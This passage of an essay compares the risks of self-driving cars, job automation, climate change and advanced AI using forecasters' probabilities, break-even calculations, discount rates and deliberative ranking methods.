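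Ranked by worst plausible case, AI comes first, followed by severe warming, job automation and self-driving vehicles. The size of the gaps depends on what counts as plausible. Excluding outcomes with less than a 1% chance by 2100 would rule out extinction by AI on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, but not on the experts' estimate of 3%. AI's worst case would then be 820 million deaths on the first estimate or 8.2 billion on the second, and AI would rank first either way. The same cutoff would probably exclude warming above 4°C.

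The time left to act depends on how long prevention takes. In the earlier example, work on AI safeguards has to start by 2037 if AGI arrives in 2047, the superforecasters' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's latest survey. If a new energy system takes thirty years to build, construction should have started in 2025 to prevent severe warming from 2055. Severe warming is more urgent on those dates, but AI is more urgent if AGI arrives in 2030.

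The deadlines for AI and climate change may both be closer than forecasters thought. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared 38 short-term forecasts from 2022 with what happened. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups' median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times the actual amount.

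This rule gives little guidance on harms that have already begun. At any time, operators can decide to withdraw self-driving cars and do it in a day, and a city can decide to open cool public rooms and do it within months. Entry-level training jobs take longer to restore, so the deadline for acting on job automation is earlier.

The next table gives each risk's place under the five rules. A shared place means that the evidence can't separate the two risks.

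| Risk | Harm now | Expected deaths | Discounted deaths | Worst plausible case | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 3rd | 4th | 4th | 5th | 5th |
| Job automation | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 4th | 3rd |
| Climate change, present harms | 1st | 1st–2nd | 1st–2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Climate change, severe end | None yet | Unknown | Unknown | 2nd | 1st–2nd |
| Advanced AI | None yet | 1st–2nd | 1st–2nd | 1st | 1st–2nd |

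### The break-even probability

The probability of an AI catastrophe is the least reliable number in these calculations. A break-even calculation starts from the better-known harm and asks how likely the catastrophe would have to be to match it. If climate change kills D people a year for n years, and the catastrophe would kill S people, the break-even probability is

p = D × n / S

At 250,000 deaths a year, climate change would kill 6.25 million people in 25 years, which is about 0.76% of a tenth of humanity (820 million people). If the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity in that period is higher than 0.76%, then AI's expected death toll is higher than climate change's.

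| Assumption | Climate deaths in 25 years | Deaths in the catastrophe | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6.25 million | 820 million | 0.76% |
| Warming prevents as many cold deaths as it adds heat deaths | 5.1 million | 820 million | 0.62% |
| Newer, higher estimate of heat deaths | 14.3 million | 820 million | 1.75% |
| Catastrophe kills two billion | 6.25 million | 2 billion | 0.31% |
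| Catastrophe kills everyone | 6.25 million | 8.2 billion | 0.076% |
| Catastrophe kills one million | 6.25 million | 1 million | None |

Forecasts for 2050 fall on both sides of 0.76%. The superforecasters' median was 0.73% in 2022 and 0.88% in 2026. The experts' median was 5% in 2022 and 2% in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Among the people who best predicted what others in the 2022 tournament would say, Hadshar also gives medians of only 0.46% for superforecasters and 0.5% for experts.

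With the higher estimate of heat deaths, the break-even rises to 1.75%. All the superforecasters' medians and the experts' forecast for slow progress are then too low for AI to match climate change. Uncertainty about present climate deaths can therefore change the ranking as easily as uncertainty about AI.

The last row of the table has no break-even, because even a certain catastrophe that killed a million people would kill fewer than climate change does in 25 years. This matters for headlines about the Delphi study. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance of AI harm that could kill millions within five years. A 20% chance of a million deaths has an expected loss of 200,000, while climate change would kill 1.25 million people in those five years. (A financial loss could also count as a catastrophe in that study.)

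The break-even rises in proportion to the length of the period, from 0.15% over five years to 2.3% over the 75 years to 2100. The superforecasters' 2026 medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 (0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%) are close to the break-even, and the experts' medians are two to three times as high. The small groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration were much further from it, at 0.12% and 20% by 2100, though they used a broader definition of catastrophe that included very low well-being.

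The comparison thus depends on which forecasters deserve more trust, and their record so far doesn't show which ones do. In its review of the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about risks by 2100.

### How much a later death should count

At a 3% discount rate, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now, and at 5%, as much as 131. The choice of rate is about how to treat people who live at different times, so evidence about the climate or AI can't show which rate is right.

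Economists have good reasons to discount money. People can invest it and have more later, and future people will probably be richer, so a pound will be worth less to them. Those who also discount lives argue that money invested now could save more people later, so a government that valued lives equally whenever they were saved would keep postponing its spending. They add that giving full weight to the distant future could require enormous sacrifices from people alive today.

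Opponents reply that being born later doesn't make a person matter less. A ten-year-old who dies in a heatwave in 2100 loses as much as one who dies this summer. Many of these opponents would still discount future harms for the chance that the victims won't exist. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate economics, used a rate of 0.1% a year for this reason.

That 0.1% was a modelling assumption that wasn't based on data, and it later caused confusion, which the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman describes in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). In a report, the Global Priorities Project treated it as an estimate of the yearly chance of human extinction, which would imply a 9.5% chance over a century. The report concluded that extinction was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person, and The Atlantic repeated the comparison.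 The group published a correction.

An analyst can consistently discount money but not lives, for example by discounting the cost of a sea wall while giving every death the same weight, whenever it happens.

### People who have not been born

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If 100 million people a year would otherwise be born over the next 1,000 years, extinction would prevent 100 billion births. A 0.38% chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 380 million future lives, more than ten times the 31 million expected deaths among people alive now.

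Counting harm over a longer period also raises the estimate for climate change, because warming lasts for centuries. If it kept killing 250,000 people a year for 1,000 years, 250 million would die, though adaptation would probably make the true number much smaller. Extending the period from 1,000 years to a million would make the loss from AI-caused extinction a thousand times larger. Deaths from this century's emissions would grow by less, so the harm from AI would increase relative to that from climate change.

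Disasters short of extinction are affected too. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest assuming at least a 1% chance that any global catastrophe leads to extinction, for example because the survivors can't rebuild and a second disaster kills them. On the figures above, a 1% chance means an expected loss of a billion future lives, more than the 820 million deaths in the catastrophe itself. The 1% is only a judgement, but it applies to a climate catastrophe as much as to one caused by AI.

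Philosophers who count future generations say that a long and happy human future would be good and that losing it would be terrible. Others reply that someone who is never born can't be harmed. They may still oppose extinction because it would kill everyone alive, and they may care about people who will certainly exist, such as those who will live with rising seas. They would therefore count harm to later generations towards the severity of climate change, but wouldn't count prevented births towards the severity of an AI catastrophe.

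### One large loss or many small ones

Sandman compares two hazards with the same expected loss. Hazard A kills 50 people a year, scattered across a country. Hazard B has a one-in-ten chance of killing all 5,000 people in a neighbourhood within the next decade, which also averages 50 deaths a year. He expects the public to accept A and reject B. Catastrophic, unfamiliar and memorable dangers frighten people more.

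Fear alone is a poor reason to spend more on B. Each of the 50 people A kills every year loses as much as each of B's victims would, and if extra spending on B saves fewer lives than it would on A, more people die overall. But a death count leaves out some of the harm from a sudden mass disaster, which can destroy families, hospitals and local knowledge together, leaving fewer people to help the survivors. This extra harm is greatest when a disaster strikes all of humanity, because no outside country could help with the recovery.

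If each death in a global catastrophe counts as two ordinary deaths, the break-even probability falls from 0.76% to 0.38%, which is below every median forecast for 2050 quoted above. If each counts as ten, it falls to 0.076%. Even a modest aversion to extreme losses therefore puts AI ahead of present climate harms in the starting case.

Aversion to extremes doesn't settle whether AI or severe warming ranks higher. Wagner and Weitzman used it to argue for action on the climate. They favour some version of the precautionary principle because ordinary cost-benefit analysis can miss "fat tails", meaning extreme outcomes that are more likely than the usual statistics suggest. The principle doesn't determine which catastrophe to guard against first, and precaution has drawbacks. Stopping AI, for instance, could also prevent medical discoveries.

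### Very small probabilities

A large enough loss can outweigh everything else in an expected-loss calculation, however unlikely it is. Some physicists have considered whether particle colliders could create "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that might destroy the Earth. Wagner and Weitzman cite upper limits on the probability from 0.0000002% to 0.002%. Multiplied by 8.2 billion people, these limits give 16 to 164,000 expected deaths. The higher number exceeds the estimate for ten million lost jobs, although job losses are common and nobody has observed a strangelet. Wagner and Weitzman conclude that the probability might as well be zero.

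If analysts count even tiny probabilities, anyone can claim the whole budget by describing a bigger disaster. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing a trillion trillion future lives has an expected loss of a trillion lives. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. An estimate of one in a trillion is also hard to trust, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is far higher.

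Ignoring every danger below a fixed probability causes a different problem, because the result depends on how dangers are divided. Suppose a government ignores dangers with less than a 0.01% chance. It would consider a danger with a 0.05% chance, but if officials divided that danger into ten scenarios of 0.005% each, it would ignore all ten. Sandman says people make a similar mistake when they treat "extremely unlikely" as "impossible".

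For AI, this debate matters mainly to people who give very low estimates. Most of the medians quoted here for extinction by 2100 lie between 0.38% and 3%, well within the range of risks that people insure against. The lowest estimate that Hadshar lists is 0.0005% by 2120, or 41,000 expected deaths among 8.2 billion people. Someone who accepts that figure would rank AI far below climate change, unless they count a vast number of future lives.

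### Risks that affect one another

Some risks in the comparison table affect others. The data centres that run AI use electricity, and generating it often releases carbon dioxide. In *The mortality cost of carbon*, Bressler estimated that emitting about 4,434 tonnes causes one extra death by 2100. If AI added 100 million tonnes a year, a figure invented for illustration, each year's emissions would cause about 22,600 deaths by that estimate. AI might also reduce emissions by helping engineers run power grids more efficiently or design better batteries. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so a cut of 0.25% would cancel the addition. It is uncertain which effect will be larger.

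Some disasters would belong in two rows. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel listed transport accidents among the ways AI could cause an event that kills at least 50 people, so a fault across a self-driving fleet could count under both vehicles and AI. The panel's median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if it progresses rapidly, and 30% if it progresses slowly. Those who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the dangers without AI were substantial too.

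Mass unemployment and an AI catastrophe share a cause, rapid progress in AI. Suppose rapid progress has a 20% chance, and mass unemployment follows in half of those cases but in only 1% of cases where progress is slow. The panel's forecasts for a catastrophe by 2050 are 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. The overall chances are then 10.8% for mass unemployment and 1.8% for a catastrophe. The chance of both is 0.51% because they share a cause, compared with 0.19% if they were unrelated.

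Mass unemployment would also be a warning. On the same assumptions, if it occurred, rapid progress would be 93% likely and the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would rise from 1.8% to 4.7%.

Analysts can still add up the expected deaths from linked risks if they count each death only once. The link matters when one disaster makes another harder to handle. A government paying unemployment benefits to millions of people while collecting less tax would have less money for controlling AI or protecting people from heat. Slowing AI could also reduce the risks from both job loss and advanced AI by giving workers time to retrain and researchers time to develop safeguards, though it would delay any benefits from AI.

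### Ranking from the same facts

No formula can make these choices, so some researchers have designed ways for groups to make them openly. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes one developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Experts first define the risks and choose the attributes that matter, such as deaths, injuries and the quality of the scientific evidence. They then describe each risk on a summary sheet with the same layout.

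Participants usually first rank the risks on their own. They then rank the attributes by importance, and the organisers calculate the risk ranking those priorities imply. A participant who says deaths matter most but has put a deadly risk near the bottom can see the conflict and reconsider. The group then discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking. Finally, each person gives another individual ranking, which can differ from the group's.

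To test the method, Florig and colleagues created an imaginary middle school with 22 health and safety risks. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001), Morgan, DeKay and colleagues asked 218 risk managers to rank risks to the school's pupils. The managers' overall judgements agreed fairly well with the rankings calculated from their priorities. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Agreement was lower for a set of "high-variance" risks.

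Imaginary risks at one school are much easier to compare than global ones. But *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has used an adapted version of the deliberative method to compare terrorism, smuggling, diseases and invasive species that cross the border.

In 2012, 26 members of the American public used the method in three workshops to rank ten dangers, from hurricanes to a terrorist nuclear bomb. Members' rankings became more alike during the day in all three groups, although in one group the change could have been due to chance. All three groups ranked pandemic flu first or second. One group ranked the nuclear bomb first, another third and another sixth, because they disagreed about how likely an attack was.

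A panel ranking the four risks would probably have the same difficulty with advanced AI. Two of the attributes that worried the 2012 participants most were the average number of deaths a year and the greatest number of deaths in a single event. Climate change is worst on the first if the panel looks only at harm so far, and AI is worst on the second. The summary sheet for AI would have to show the whole range of forecasts, and the organisers could ask members to rank the risks again using low, middle and high probabilities. If two members still disagreed at the same probability, they would be disagreeing about values rather than forecasts.
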